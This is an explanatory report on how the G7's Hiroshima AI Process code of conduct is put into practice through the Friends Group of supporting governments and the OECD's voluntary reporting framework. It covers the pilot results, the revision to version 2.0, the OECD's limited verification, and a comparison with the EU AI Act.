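# Implementing the Hiroshima AI Process: the Friends Group and the OECD reporting framework

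## What did the G7 agree in 2023, and how did it become a reporting scheme?

The G7, a group of large industrial democracies, started the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) in May 2023 to work on governing advanced artificial intelligence. Japan chaired the group at the time and hosted its summit in Hiroshima. The best-known product of the process is a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI systems. Since 2024 the G7 governments have tried to put the code into practice mainly through a Friends Group of supporting countries, which Japan launched in May 2024, and a reporting framework run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The framework is a questionnaire in which organisations describe publicly how they apply the code.

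The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part (Reuters, October 2023). The group has no founding treaty, no permanent staff and no power to make law. One country holds the presidency each calendar year, hosts the meetings of leaders and ministers, and largely decides what they work on. Japan held it in 2023, Italy in 2024, Canada in 2025 and France in 2026. A project therefore lasts only if the next host takes it up. Japan and Italy held a hand-over event for the Hiroshima process in Rome on 22 January 2024. In *The G7 Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems*, the Istituto Affari Internazionali described the event as the start of a campaign to bring organisations into the code.

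The OECD is an intergovernmental organisation in Paris that produces research and policy standards. It has a standing secretariat, which the G7 lacks, but like the G7 it cannot compel companies to do anything. It had worked on AI policy since 2016. Its 2019 recommendation on AI was the first intergovernmental standard on the subject, according to the OECD (2024).

### The 2023 package

G7 leaders welcomed the code of conduct, along with guiding principles for developers, on 30 October 2023. Their digital ministers endorsed a larger package, the Comprehensive Policy Framework, on 1 December, and the leaders endorsed it on 6 December. The ministers' statement (G7, 2023) lists four elements: an OECD report on the risks and opportunities of generative AI, the guiding principles, the code of conduct, and joint projects such as a competition for ideas to counter disinformation. In December the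 G7 also extended the principles to everyone who deploys or uses advanced AI, and added a twelfth, on digital literacy and sharing information about new risks.

The other 11 principles reappear in the code as headings, nearly word for word, with more detailed guidance under most of them. In the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, organisations are to:

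1. identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life, with both internal and independent testing;
2. find and fix vulnerabilities, incidents and patterns of misuse after release;
3. report publicly what their systems can and cannot do, and which uses are appropriate;
4. share information and report incidents among developers, governments, civil society and academia;
5. adopt and disclose policies on AI governance and risk management;
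6. invest in security, including safeguards against insiders;
7. develop watermarks or other means of recognising AI-generated content, where technically feasible;
8. give priority to research and investment that reduce risks;
9. give priority to AI that addresses problems such as climate change, health and education;
10. help to develop, and where appropriate adopt, international technical standards;
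11. manage the quality of input data and protect personal data and intellectual property.

Parts of the text are fairly concrete. Under the first action, the G7 named dangers for developers to test for, including models that copy themselves, train other models, or help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Much of the rest is loose. The Government of Japan says the drafters kept the wording somewhat abstract so that parties with different views could agree to it. Matsuo Yutaka, the University of Tokyo professor who chairs Japan's AI Strategy Council, thought it was a great achievement to include as much detail as they did.

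The code is not binding. The G7 called it "voluntary guidance" and qualified many of the actions with "as appropriate" or "where feasible". A few passages sound firmer (organisations "commit to devote attention" to the dangers just mentioned), but they have no treaty behind them, and no supervisor or penalty to enforce them. Governments may also implement the actions in their own ways. The G7 presented the code as something for organisations to follow while governments worked out more lasting rules. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an American advocacy group, welcomed the process but told G7 leaders in June 2025 that voluntary commitments would not give the legal clarity needed to protect human rights (CAIDP, *Hiroshima AI Process*).

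A voluntary code can still change behaviour if outsiders can see who keeps to it, but in 2023 they could not. An organisation could endorse the code by saying so, as the AI developer Inflection AI did in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* on the day the leaders issued it. The ministers planned a website listing the organisations that had committed to the code, but the list would record only their promises. It could include both a company that hired outside experts to attack its model before release and one that changed nothing. The code's third action called for public reports on individual AI systems, but it gave developers no common format for reporting how they carried out the other ten actions.

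The G7 governments had anticipated this problem and promised in the code itself to develop "monitoring tools and mechanisms to help organizations stay accountable", in consultation with the OECD and others. The ministers' work plan of December 2023 left that task to the Italian presidency.

### From monitoring to a questionnaire

Italy hosted its first ministerial meeting on the subject in Verona and Trento on 14 and 15 March 2024. In the G7's *Ministerial Declaration* (2024), usually called the Trento declaration, ministers agreed to develop mechanisms, with the OECD's support, for monitoring how organisations that voluntarily commit to the code apply it. According to an annex, the G7's *Advancing the Outcomes of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process (HAIP)*, the purpose of monitoring was to foster accountability and to understand the "impact and effectiveness" of the code. The ministers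 did not decide what kind of mechanism they wanted, and their officials in the G7's digital and technology working group then asked the OECD to identify one.

By the time the G7 leaders met in Apulia from 13 to 15 June, the group had chosen self-reporting. In their communiqué, the leaders welcomed work on "a reporting framework for monitoring" the code and looked forward to a trial of it before the digital ministers met again in October. They also promised a brand to identify participating organisations, which gave companies a reason to volunteer because they could show it to customers.

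The framework relies on self-reporting, so each organisation describes its own conduct and readers have to judge the description. Monitoring could instead have meant inspections, or an outside body grading companies against the code.

Companies also helped shape the questions. The OECD, in *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, lists 17 members of the task force that informed the framework's development. Most were businesses, including Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The few others included the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, France's national metrology laboratory and SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk. Involving developers was practical because they know which questions they can answer without revealing trade secrets, but it also meant that the firms under scrutiny helped decide what they would be asked.

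The resulting draft, the OECD's *Reporting Framework for the International Code of Conduct* (2024), was long and followed the code closely, action by action. It mixed open questions, multiple choice, and yes-or-no questions followed by "If yes, please elaborate". One open question was how the organisation defines different types of risk, such as "unreasonable" ones, and one yes-or-no question was whether testing takes place in secure environments. The drafters split the first action into three parts, on identifying, evaluating and managing risks, and reprinted the same full-page extract from the code at the start of each. Respondents had to complete the online form in a single session.

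### What the pilot found

The OECD tested the draft from 19 July to 6 September 2024. (The Italian presidency's summary gives 9 July as the opening date, but the OECD and the G7 ministers both give the 19th.) Twenty organisations responded, from ten countries: the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel, Britain, Germany, Spain, Switzerland, Denmark and the Netherlands. None came from France, or from Italy, which was running the exercise. Respondents included large technology companies, start-ups, research institutes, universities, and consultancies that audit AI systems or advise on compliance. The OECD did not publish their names with the findings.

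*Towards a Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process Code of Conduct Reporting Framework* (2024), the OECD's report on the pilot, explains that G7 members kept the submissions confidential so that participants would speak freely. That was sensible for a test of the form, but it meant the pilot gave the public no information about how any company applied the code. The OECD's summary is the only account of what participants thought.

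They liked the coverage of the draft and its close fit with the code, and several thought it could become an international standard for AI reporting. Their complaints were more specific, and the OECD counted them:

| What participants asked for | Organisations (of 20) |
|---|---|
| Merge repetitive questions | 14 |
| Allow bullet points, links and other formatting | 13 |
| Give clearer instructions, with word limits and examples | 12 |
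| Explain key terms | 9 |
| Align the form with other voluntary reporting schemes | 6 |
| Explain how answers would be used and shared | 6 |

Most of these requests are about the work of filling in the form, which the respondents had just done. The request for definitions is more fundamental, because readers can compare organisations' practices only if the terms are clear. Nine organisations were unsure about terms that included "advanced AI systems", "unreasonable risks" and "significant incidents". If two companies define a "significant incident" differently, both can truthfully report that they document all of them while doing quite different things.

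The companies that wanted alignment had already made similar promises elsewhere, and they cited AI companies' voluntary commitments to the White House and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which leading developers made in May 2024. Four of the six organisations that asked how the OECD would use their answers also feared the release of commercially sensitive information. Participants suggested different levels of disclosure, so that a company could choose to have its answers appear only in aggregate. The OECD replied in its report that it expected answers to the final version to be public, and that organisations should leave out sensitive material. This protects trade secrets and keeps the reports open to outside readers, but it also lets each company decide what counts as sensitive. None of the requests the OECD listed concerned checking whether answers were true.

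### The final text and the launch

The OECD presented the results to G7 members on 18 September, and the digital ministers discussed them at Cernobbio on 15 October. In their joint statement, the ministers thanked the participants, said they aimed to advance the framework by the end of the year, and repeated the promise of a brand. The G7 Italian Presidency's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), published the same day, sets out the plan for revision. The OECD would map existing AI reporting frameworks to avoid duplication, use that map to shorten the text while keeping it in line with the code, design a better online form, and propose the brand.

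Italy announced on 23 December, a week before its presidency ended, that the G7 had agreed the final text. The G7 Italian Presidency's *G7 Digital & Tech Working Group Finalizes Reporting Framework* (2024) lists the framework's aims as transparency, accountability, comparability and the spread of good practices. It omits the second purpose stated at Trento in March, which was to find out whether the code has any effect. A questionnaire could hardly have shown that, because measuring the effect requires knowing what companies did before the code, or what similar companies do without it.

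The revised form addressed several of the complaints. It had seven thematic sections, whereas the draft had gone through 11 actions one by one, according to Inside Global Tech's *OECD Launches Voluntary Reporting Framework on AI Risk Management Practices* (2025). Organisations could also save their work on the new website and return to it later. The OECD said it had aligned the questions with several other systems for managing AI risk. The brand does not seem to have been ready, since neither the Italian presidency in December nor the OECD at the launch announced anything about it.

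By then Canada held the G7 presidency. On 4 February 2025 Italy handed it the work at another event in Rome, where officials from Canada, Italy and Japan promised continuity, as the Istituto Affari Internazionali reported in *Reporting Framework for the G7 HAIP Code of Conduct* (2025). On 7 February the OECD and the French government launched the framework, just before political leaders and AI companies met in Paris for France's AI Action Summit. The OECD invited first reports by 15 April, after which organisations could submit at any time and update their reports every year.

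By the day of the launch, the OECD announced, thirteen companies had pledged to report: Amazon, Anthropic, Fujitsu, Google, KDDI, Microsoft, NEC, NTT, OpenAI, Preferred Networks, Rakuten, Salesforce and SoftBank. This was a strong start for a voluntary scheme, since the list included several of the developers whose models had prompted the Hiroshima process. But it was lopsided, with seven Japanese companies, six American ones and none from Canada or Europe, although four of the G7's seven countries are European. Meta and Mistral AI, which had both sat on the task force, had not pledged.

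## What is the Friends Group, and what does it do?

The Friends Group is for governments, unlike the reporting framework, which is for companies and other organisations. Japan's prime minister, Kishida Fumio, launched the group in Paris on 2 May 2024, at an event alongside the OECD's annual ministerial meeting. Japan chaired that year's meeting (Nordot, 2024). Kishida said that 49 countries and regions had joined but did not name them, according to Fortune's *‘We must also confront the dark side of AI’* (2024).

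A government joins by declaring support for the "spirit" of the Hiroshima process, which in practice means its guiding principles and code of conduct. Joining creates no legal duty for the government and does not oblige companies on its territory to follow the code. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources described the framework as consistent with the country's existing approach to AI, so joining apparently required no change of policy. The department hoped the group would bring more Indo-Pacific voices into the discussion. Harayama Yuko heads the Tokyo centre that supports experts of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental initiative on responsible AI. She thought the lack of legal obligations set the group apart from other international frameworks, according to NICT's *Closing Keynote Speech at the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group Meeting* (2025).

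### Who has joined

Kenya, Brunei, Nigeria, Israel, Cambodia and Vietnam joined later in 2024, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, which hosts the group's meetings. Malaysia, Indonesia and Egypt followed in 2025. That made 57 countries and one region, the European Union, in Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners’ Community* (2025), published that October. The countries on that list fall into these regions:

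| Region | Countries | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 31 | All 27 EU states, Iceland, Norway, Serbia, United Kingdom |
| Southeast Asia | 8 | Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Vietnam |
| Americas | 7 | Argentina, Canada, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Mexico, United States |
| Other Asia and Pacific | 5 | Australia, India, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea |
| Middle East | 3 | Israel, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates |
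| Africa | 3 | Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria |

More than half the countries on the list were European, and it included 37 of the OECD's 38 members, all but Switzerland. By March 2026 the group had grown to 66 countries and regions, according to *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process Friends* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. Switzerland and Peru sent ministers to that meeting, and the Philippines sent officials. All three had presumably joined, since the hosts recorded only Brazil as an observer.

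China is the most important absentee, since it is the main rival of the United States in advanced AI. It signed the Bletchley Declaration, the statement on AI safety that Britain sponsored in November 2023. Russia, Brazil and Saudi Arabia were also missing from the October list. In *Shaping Global AI Governance*, published in May 2024 by the American think tank CSIS, the legal scholars Hiroki Habuka and David Socol de la Osa argue that a narrower group has an advantage, because the G7 countries are all democracies and can agree on human rights and the rule of law as well as safety. That argument fits the Friends Group less well, because its members include one-party states such as Laos and Vietnam.

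China has since promoted its own organisation. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to found the World AI Cooperation Organisation, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). The signatories included Russia, Brazil and Serbia. Serbia already belonged to the Friends Group, so supporting the Hiroshima process evidently does not stop a government from joining a Chinese-led alternative.

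### Meetings, partners and training

Senior officials from about 40 countries and regions attended the group's first in-person meeting, in Tokyo on 27 and 28 February 2025. They presented their AI policies to one another, heard from experts and international organisations, and visited the technology company NEC and a government research institute, according to *Results of the Friends Group Meeting* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

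On the second day Japan announced the Partners' Community, for companies and other organisations that support the group. The community is meant to help member governments understand and apply the process, and to persuade more AI developers to report. Partners accept no financial or other obligations, according to the ministry's slides on international developments in the process, *広島ＡＩプロセス等の国際動向* (2025).

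The 16 founding partners were 12 companies, the OECD, the World Bank, Japan's development agency JICA, and the non-profit SaferAI. All 12 companies had already pledged to report when the OECD launched the framework three weeks earlier. The community grew to 26 organisations by October 2025, adding Anthropic, Adobe, the United Nations Development Programme and others, and to 38 by March 2026. Reporting grew much more slowly. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a Brookings Institution study, counted 24 reports by late November 2025. CAIDP, itself a partner, counted 25 reporting organisations on 4 May 2026. Some newer partners may have been waiting for version 2.0 of the questionnaire.

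Japan hosted a second meeting in Tokyo on 15 and 16 March 2026, with the OECD and the World Bank as co-hosts. In February, *Japan to Host Ministerial Meeting on AI Use in March* (Jiji Press, 2026) reported that Prime Minister Takaichi Sanae had announced it as a ministerial meeting. Nine countries took part at ministerial level, and Japan was the only G7 country among them. 34 members attended, fewer than the previous year, although the group had gained 11 members since then.

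At the meeting, the OECD announced a pilot of the revised reporting framework, and the World Bank announced an AI Academy to train people in developing countries. The members also adopted an action plan for the following year (Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, 2026). The plan is a list of voluntary projects, most of them led by partners. Egypt, Japan, Singapore and Thailand are the only governments named as leading any.

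Several of the projects deal directly with the code. Singapore and Japan plan to map it against the AI guide of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), which would show governments and companies where the two overlap. Thailand plans a workshop with the OECD to test a toolkit for governments that are writing AI policy. Other entries describe work that companies were doing anyway. Autodesk, for instance, lists the more than 40 "transparency cards" it has published about AI features in its products, and Salesforce lists its free online courses. The plan has no common targets and does not provide for members to report on what they delivered.

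Developing countries have already received some support. JICA ran an online course on AI for people in the Global South in 2025, and Thailand's foreign ministry built its planned workshop on an earlier one held on 6 August that year. In March 2026 Japan invited AI officials from Brazil, Cambodia, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam for a week. They attended the Friends Group meeting and visited start-ups and research laboratories, according to the Japanese foreign ministry's *Visit Program to Japan for AI Policy Officials from the Global South* (2026).

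It is hard to say how much of this support depends on the group. The visit was also meant to introduce the officials to Japan's AI industry. *AI Diplomacy*, from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists separate AI programmes with India, ASEAN, Central Asia and Africa, and includes expanding Japanese AI business abroad among the country's aims. So Japan might well have offered similar training without a Friends Group. Takaichi (2026), in *The Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process*, also spoke of joint research and of AI that reflects each country's language and culture, but gave no dates or funding amounts.

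### Does a light commitment help?

Supporters think the group can be broad because its members have to do so little. Callegari and Alaamer (2025), of the World Economic Forum, which is also a partner, argue that the process is a flexible framework that can connect different national systems. For example, the EU has a broad AI law, while Japan has relied more on guidance. A binding agreement would probably require one of them to change its approach, but both can support the code as it stands.

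Habuka and Socol de la Osa explain how a voluntary text could have practical effects. Legislators can borrow from it, companies can refer to it in contracts, and courts can consider it when they decide who is liable for harm. If many governments draw on the same text, a company that operates in several countries faces fewer conflicting demands. Japan, for example, put the guiding principles into its AI guidelines for business, but it had led the drafting and did this before the Friends Group existed.

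The group also gives governments outside the G7 a place in the discussion. Ministers from Malaysia and Cambodia gave the keynote speeches in March 2026. But the G7 settled the code before the group existed, so these governments are discussing only how to apply it. Callegari and Alaamer warn that models of AI governance shaped outside the Global South could reinforce digital divides, and the same objection applies to the Hiroshima code.

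The same light commitment also supports the argument that the group changes little. A government can join because it already agrees with the principles, and then do nothing more. The code's actions are for organisations to take, and a government's membership gives them no new reason to do so. Of the 24 reports that Bogen and colleagues counted, 20 came from four G7 countries: Japan, the United States, Canada and Germany. The other four came from Denmark, Israel, Romania and South Korea. None came from Southeast Asia, Africa or Latin America.

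The official accounts of the two meetings also don't mention any law or policy that a member adopted because it had joined. Such effects can take years and are hard to trace to one source. So far, the evidence shows that the group is a useful network for officials and companies, but that the code has been applied very little beyond the countries that wrote it.

### Members whose companies could not report

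One reason for the narrow spread of reports lies in the rules. Under version 1, an organisation could report only if it was based in an OECD country, a GPAI country, or a jurisdiction that adheres to the OECD's recommendation on AI. Membership of the Friends Group did not count. Bogen and colleagues found that this shut out organisations from 13 member countries:

- **Southeast Asia:** Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam
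- **Africa:** Kenya and Nigeria
- **Middle East:** the United Arab Emirates
- **European Union:** Bulgaria, Croatia and Cyprus

The three EU cases are doubtful because the EU as an institution adheres to the OECD recommendation, and Bogen and colleagues could not say whether that makes organisations in these countries eligible. That leaves ten definite cases. Indonesia and Thailand are negotiating to join the OECD, which would solve the problem for them.

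Even the lower figure is awkward for the group, because the excluded countries are mostly the ones that broadened its membership. They include seven of the eight Southeast Asian members on the October 2025 list and two of the three African members. Of the nine countries known to have joined between the launch and that October, only Israel and Egypt were eligible. Japan's slides on the first meeting listed closer ties with developing countries and more reports from AI developers in member countries among its aims. The eligibility rule put those two aims in conflict, because a Malaysian developer could follow every action in the code and still have no way to report through the OECD.

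The practical loss may be modest for now, since most leading developers are based in countries that qualify. But Bogen and colleagues see significant AI development in Indonesia, the United Arab Emirates, Thailand and Nigeria, and recommend opening the framework to all Friends Group members. It is unclear whether version 2.0 did so. CAIDP describes the revision as streamlined and improved, and Japan's communications ministry reported the start of the pilot, but neither mentions a change in who may report.

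### Proposals for a second code

Habuka and Socol de la Osa wanted the G7 to improve the code itself as more countries came to support it. Three weeks after the Friends Group's launch, they wrote that the code "lacks specificity to serve as useful material guidance" and sketched a "Code of Conduct 2.0". It would start with a glossary, including a test for which AI systems count as "advanced". It would also list common risks, such as false outputs, deepfakes and copyright infringement, and sort systems by how much harm they could do. Companies would use standard formats for transparency reports and for sharing incident information.

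Habuka and Socol de la Osa's more ambitious ideas would have added outside checks. High-risk systems would need certification, and auditors would follow common procedures. People harmed by AI would have ways to seek redress, and governments might shift the burden of proof in their favour. Habuka and Socol de la Osa also suggested special rules for governments' own use of AI and extending the code to deployers and users. They returned to the subject in an academic journal with *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (2025), a week after the OECD launched the reporting framework.

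The G7 does not appear to have written a second code. CAIDP's chronology of the process, which runs to spring 2026, lists no revision of the 2023 text. The reporting framework comes closest to what the two scholars proposed, since it gives organisations a common set of questions and accepts reports from deployers as well as developers. The scholars deserve little credit for it, because G7 ministers had decided to monitor the code two months before the proposals appeared.

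The framework also solved only part of the problem they had identified. According to Bogen and colleagues, the OECD defines advanced AI systems as machine-based systems that infer from inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or content. This definition could describe almost any AI system, so it does not establish which ones are advanced. CAIDP's chronology mentions no steps towards certification, common audits or redress. In January 2026, Bogen and colleagues still recommended that reports disclose whether anyone had independently audited their contents.

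## What must a reporting organisation do, and what does the OECD check?

A reporting organisation answers the OECD's questionnaire, confirms that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge, and lets the OECD publish them in full. The OECD checks that the organisation is eligible, that it has answered every question and that its links work, but does not check whether the answers are true.

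### One report from start to finish

The eligibility rule in the OECD's frequently asked questions (FAQ) shut out companies from at least ten Friends Group countries, and the OECD does not seem to have relaxed it. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a website for trying out the new version, still based eligibility on jurisdiction. None of the reports the OECD had published by the end of November 2026 came from an excluded country.

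The organisation then fills in an online form. The OECD estimated during the 2026 pilot that this takes three to four hours, depending on how readily staff can find and agree on the information. That may be realistic for a small firm, but a large developer will probably need much longer because its lawyers, security staff and researchers all have to approve a public text.

Before submitting, the organisation ticks a box to confirm that the information is accurate and truthful "to the best of your knowledge", so an honest mistake does not make the confirmation false. The organisation is also responsible for leaving out confidential, proprietary and personal information. The OECD then publishes the report in full under the organisation's name. It may also ask for supporting material, which it keeps private, or for an extra submission between annual reports.

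### The questions

The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, the first version of the questionnaire, had 39 questions under seven themes. Version 2.0 has 31 numbered questions but keeps the themes and their links to the 11 actions of the code:

| Theme | Actions of the code | Questions in version 1 | Questions in version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying and evaluating risks | 1, 4, 6, 10 | 8 | 6 |
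| Managing risks and information security | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 | 8 | 8 |
| Transparency about advanced AI systems | 3, 4, 5, 10, 11 | 5 | 6 |
| Governance and handling of incidents | 2, 4, 5, 10, 11 | 8 | 5 |
| Recognising AI-generated content | 7, 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Research and investment in safety | 1, 7, 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Benefits to people and society | 9 | 4 | 2 |

Some version 1 questions were short and direct. Under risk management, for example, the OECD asked, "When does testing take place in secure environments, if at all, and how?" and "Does your organization have an insider threat detection program?" A company without such a programme would have had to say so or avoid the question.

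A company could avoid a question fairly easily, because many of the 39 combined several questions. The insider question was the last of five parts of an item on security. Another item covered the metrics a company uses to evaluate risks, who can report vulnerabilities to it, and whether it rewards people who do. A company could write at length about its metrics, skip the rewards, and still appear to have answered. Almost every answer was free text, and the OECD marked only one question as yes or no, the one on whether the organisation uses incident reports to identify risks.

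### What the OECD does and does not verify

OECD staff check the organisation's jurisdiction, whether its answers are complete, and whether readers can open its links and other supporting materials. The OECD states in its FAQ that it "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions". It adds on its current website that it does not review, screen or redact the content before publication.

If a company reports that independent experts tested its model and links to a summary, the OECD will confirm that the company filled in the answer and that the link opens. It will not check who the experts were, how much access they had, or whether the company fixed the problems they found.

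An organisation that commits to the code and completes the questionnaire is listed under the HAIP brand, a page on the OECD's website with participants' names, logos and reports. The OECD warns that a listing is not an endorsement of an organisation's practices or AI systems, or a certification that the organisation complies with the code. The warning is necessary because a customer who sees a company's logo on an intergovernmental organisation's website could easily assume that someone has inspected the company.

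The OECD may remove an organisation from the brand page if:

- it turns out not to be based in an eligible jurisdiction;
- it has not completed the questionnaire for more than a year;
- it does not respond in time to a request for a further submission;
- it acted in a way that does not match its report, or gave information that was not accurate and true to the best of its knowledge.

Only the last of these deals with honesty, and it is hard to see how the OECD would apply it. The FAQ has no complaints procedure and names no investigator. Since OECD staff do not examine the substance of reports, a case would presumably have to start with a journalist, a regulator or an employee who noticed a contradiction, and even then the OECD would not have to act.

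### Do organisations have to report every year?

The OECD has been inconsistent about whether organisations must report annually. Under the FAQ, they must complete the questionnaire at least every 12 months. But when the OECD launched the framework in February 2025, it only "invited" them to update their reports annually, as Inside Global Tech noted at the time. OECD (2026) used the same word for version 2.0.

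In practice the annual report has been optional. All 25 reports from 2025 were still on the OECD's website on 30 November 2026, but nine of the organisations that filed them had not published another under the same name for more than a year: Amazon, ABEJA, AI21, KYP.ai, Milestone, Preferred Networks, SoftBank, TELUS Digital and West Lake. TELUS Digital's parent company, TELUS, had filed a new one. Old reports might stay online after an organisation is delisted, but there is no sign that the OECD has delisted any.

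Most of the organisations that did report again were late too. OpenAI and Microsoft, for example, first reported in April 2025 and submitted their next reports between June and September 2026. Only Hitachi and Infosys, which had first reported in late 2025, reported again within 12 months. The OECD was partly responsible for the delays because it was replacing the questionnaire when the updates were due. It could hardly have penalised the organisations for waiting.

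### What changed in version 2.0

The OECD piloted version 2.0 of the reporting framework with organisations from seven countries, then launched it in Paris on 28 May 2026 alongside a meeting of the G7's digital ministers. According to the OECD's press release, the revision was meant to extend the framework beyond large model developers, and especially to help small and medium-sized firms take part.

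Respondents now start by choosing one or more roles. Model developers design and train AI models, application developers build products that use those models, and deployers put the products to use. The OECD recommends 30 of the 31 questions for model developers, 30 for application developers and 22 for deployers. Deployers can skip questions on topics such as copyright and secure testing, but a small firm that only uses a chatbot still faces a long form. Many questions also have several parts (the one on cybersecurity has five), so the drop from 39 questions to 31 overstates how much shorter the form has become.

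The bigger change is that many questions now combine tick boxes with free text. *Inside AI risk management* (OECD, 2026) explains that readers can see how many organisations report a practice as well as how each one carries it out. In version 1, by contrast, the OECD's first question was how an organisation defines or classifies types of AI risk, "such as unreasonable risks", with one text box for the answer.

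The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* has two questions on how an organisation classifies risks and sets thresholds for them. The organisation first ticks the methods it uses, such as its own classification of risks, an external standard, or thresholds for dangerous capabilities that trigger stronger safeguards. It must then explain in writing how it sets the thresholds at which severe risks "may be considered 'unreasonable'" unless it reduces them adequately. A threshold might be based on a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon, or on how serious and reversible the harm would be. An organisation without formal thresholds can instead describe how it makes such decisions.

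The new wording is an improvement. Under version 1, a company could list its categories of risk without explaining when a risk becomes unacceptable. Now a reader can find the companies that claim to have thresholds and compare them. But the OECD still does not define "unreasonable", although participants in the 2024 pilot found the term unclear. Two companies can therefore tick the same box and tolerate very different levels of danger. Tick boxes also make it easy to claim a lot. "Internal red teaming", in which staff attack a system to find its weaknesses, could describe one afternoon's work or several months'.

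Version 2.0 adds the framework's first questions about AI agents, which are systems that can plan and act with some autonomy, for example by using other software. Organisations now report whether they build or deploy agents and which controls they apply: limits on what an agent can do, human approval of sensitive actions, monitoring, or logs. They can also tick "Not currently implemented", which makes it easy to admit a gap. Other boxes cover emergency controls, such as withdrawing an agent's authority, and risks that arise when several agents interact. Of the first 31 organisations to use version 2.0, 26 build or deploy agents, according to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI* (2026).

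Most questions include a field where organisations can name tools and metrics from the OECD's online catalogue or suggest new ones. This could make the reports more useful to outsiders, who can look up a named test and judge whether it suits the purpose. They cannot do this if a company writes only that it tests its models rigorously.

Some of the new wording is weaker. In version 1, the OECD asked about harmful bias, discrimination and disinformation. None of those words appears in version 2.0, which instead has questions on fairness, "differential outcomes across user groups" and "information integrity". The OECD also removed the references to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. It did not mention these changes among the key updates it announced. Companies can still write about bias, but readers will find it harder to tell which companies chose not to.

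In version 1, organisations answered the copyright question by explaining in their own words how they protect intellectual property. They now choose from a list of "safeguards". Some of these are real, such as respecting a website's machine-readable request not to use its content for training. But the list also includes training that makes "non-consumptive use" of data and preparing data through a "transformative" process, phrases taken from the legal case that AI developers make for training on copyrighted work without permission. A company that ticks these boxes has stated its legal position and may have done nothing to protect authors or artists.

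### How does the scheme compare with EU law?

The European Union's AI Act covers many of the same topics, but it is binding. Developers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many kinds of task, must document how they test their models and where the training data came from. If a model poses "systemic risk", the developer must also assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents, as EIPA's *Understanding General Purpose AI* explains.

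The EU has its own code of practice to help developers meet these duties. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) divides the code's requirements into two tiers, one for all developers of general-purpose models and one on safety and security for models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, as with the Hiroshima code, but a developer that refuses to sign the EU code must still obey the law and show in some other way that it does (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

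In June 2026, the French AI safety organisation CeSIA compared version 2.0 with the Act and the EU code. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks* (2026), by Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie and Jonathan Salter, reports that 80% of the questions concern matters that the EU rules also cover, and that 58% of those align strongly or partly with the EU requirements. Together, these figures mean that about 46% of all the questions align at least partly, a more modest result than the substantial overlap Ségerie and Salter describe.

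The overlap still saves work for companies that operate in Europe, because they can reuse evidence they gathered for the EU when they write a Hiroshima report. However, the OECD warns that taking part does not amount to compliance with any other framework. The European Commission's *Why your organisation should learn about HAIP* likewise presents the scheme as a complement to the law.

The EU's rules for general-purpose models and the OECD framework differ most in enforcement. The EU's rules took effect on 2 August 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls. Developers of models already on the market have another year before enforcement begins (Hill, 2025, *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The OECD can ask for supporting information, but it has no access to models, and its harshest penalty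 is removal from a web page.

The Hiroshima scheme has some advantages over the EU's rules for these models. It publishes every report and is open to companies in countries without a comparable law. It also includes deployers and covers subjects such as digital education. This makes it useful for learning what organisations say they do, but the EU is better placed to check whether those claims are true.

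### Should reporting stay voluntary?

Business at OECD, which represents companies in the OECD's work, gave the framework cautious support the day before the first reports were due. Its *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2025) called the framework a "promising potential tool" for making AI governance more coherent across countries. A common format would let companies show what they do and make their measures easier to compare. It would also encourage governments to have similar expectations, which helps firms that operate in several countries. The statement described reporting as voluntary and at each organisation's discretion, but did not discuss whether it should ever become compulsory.

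Paula Goldman of Salesforce made a similar argument in July 2026, in the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*. She sees conflicting national rules as a main obstacle to responsible use of AI, because countries define risk and transparency differently. Salesforce contributed to version 2.0, so it has an interest in the framework's success. Her complaint is still reasonable, but it supports any common rules, including binding ones.

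Speakers at the Paris summit in February 2025 were more sceptical (Hersey, 2025, *Big tech voluntary pledges on AI reporting bring confusion, summit hears*). Lisa Soder, of the think tank Interface, found that what companies had published under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments contained many phrases such as "we may decide" to share information with governments. She argued that lawmakers should consider putting the commitments on a "legislative footing". No Hiroshima reports had come out yet, but the OECD's free-text boxes leave room for the same kind of hedging.

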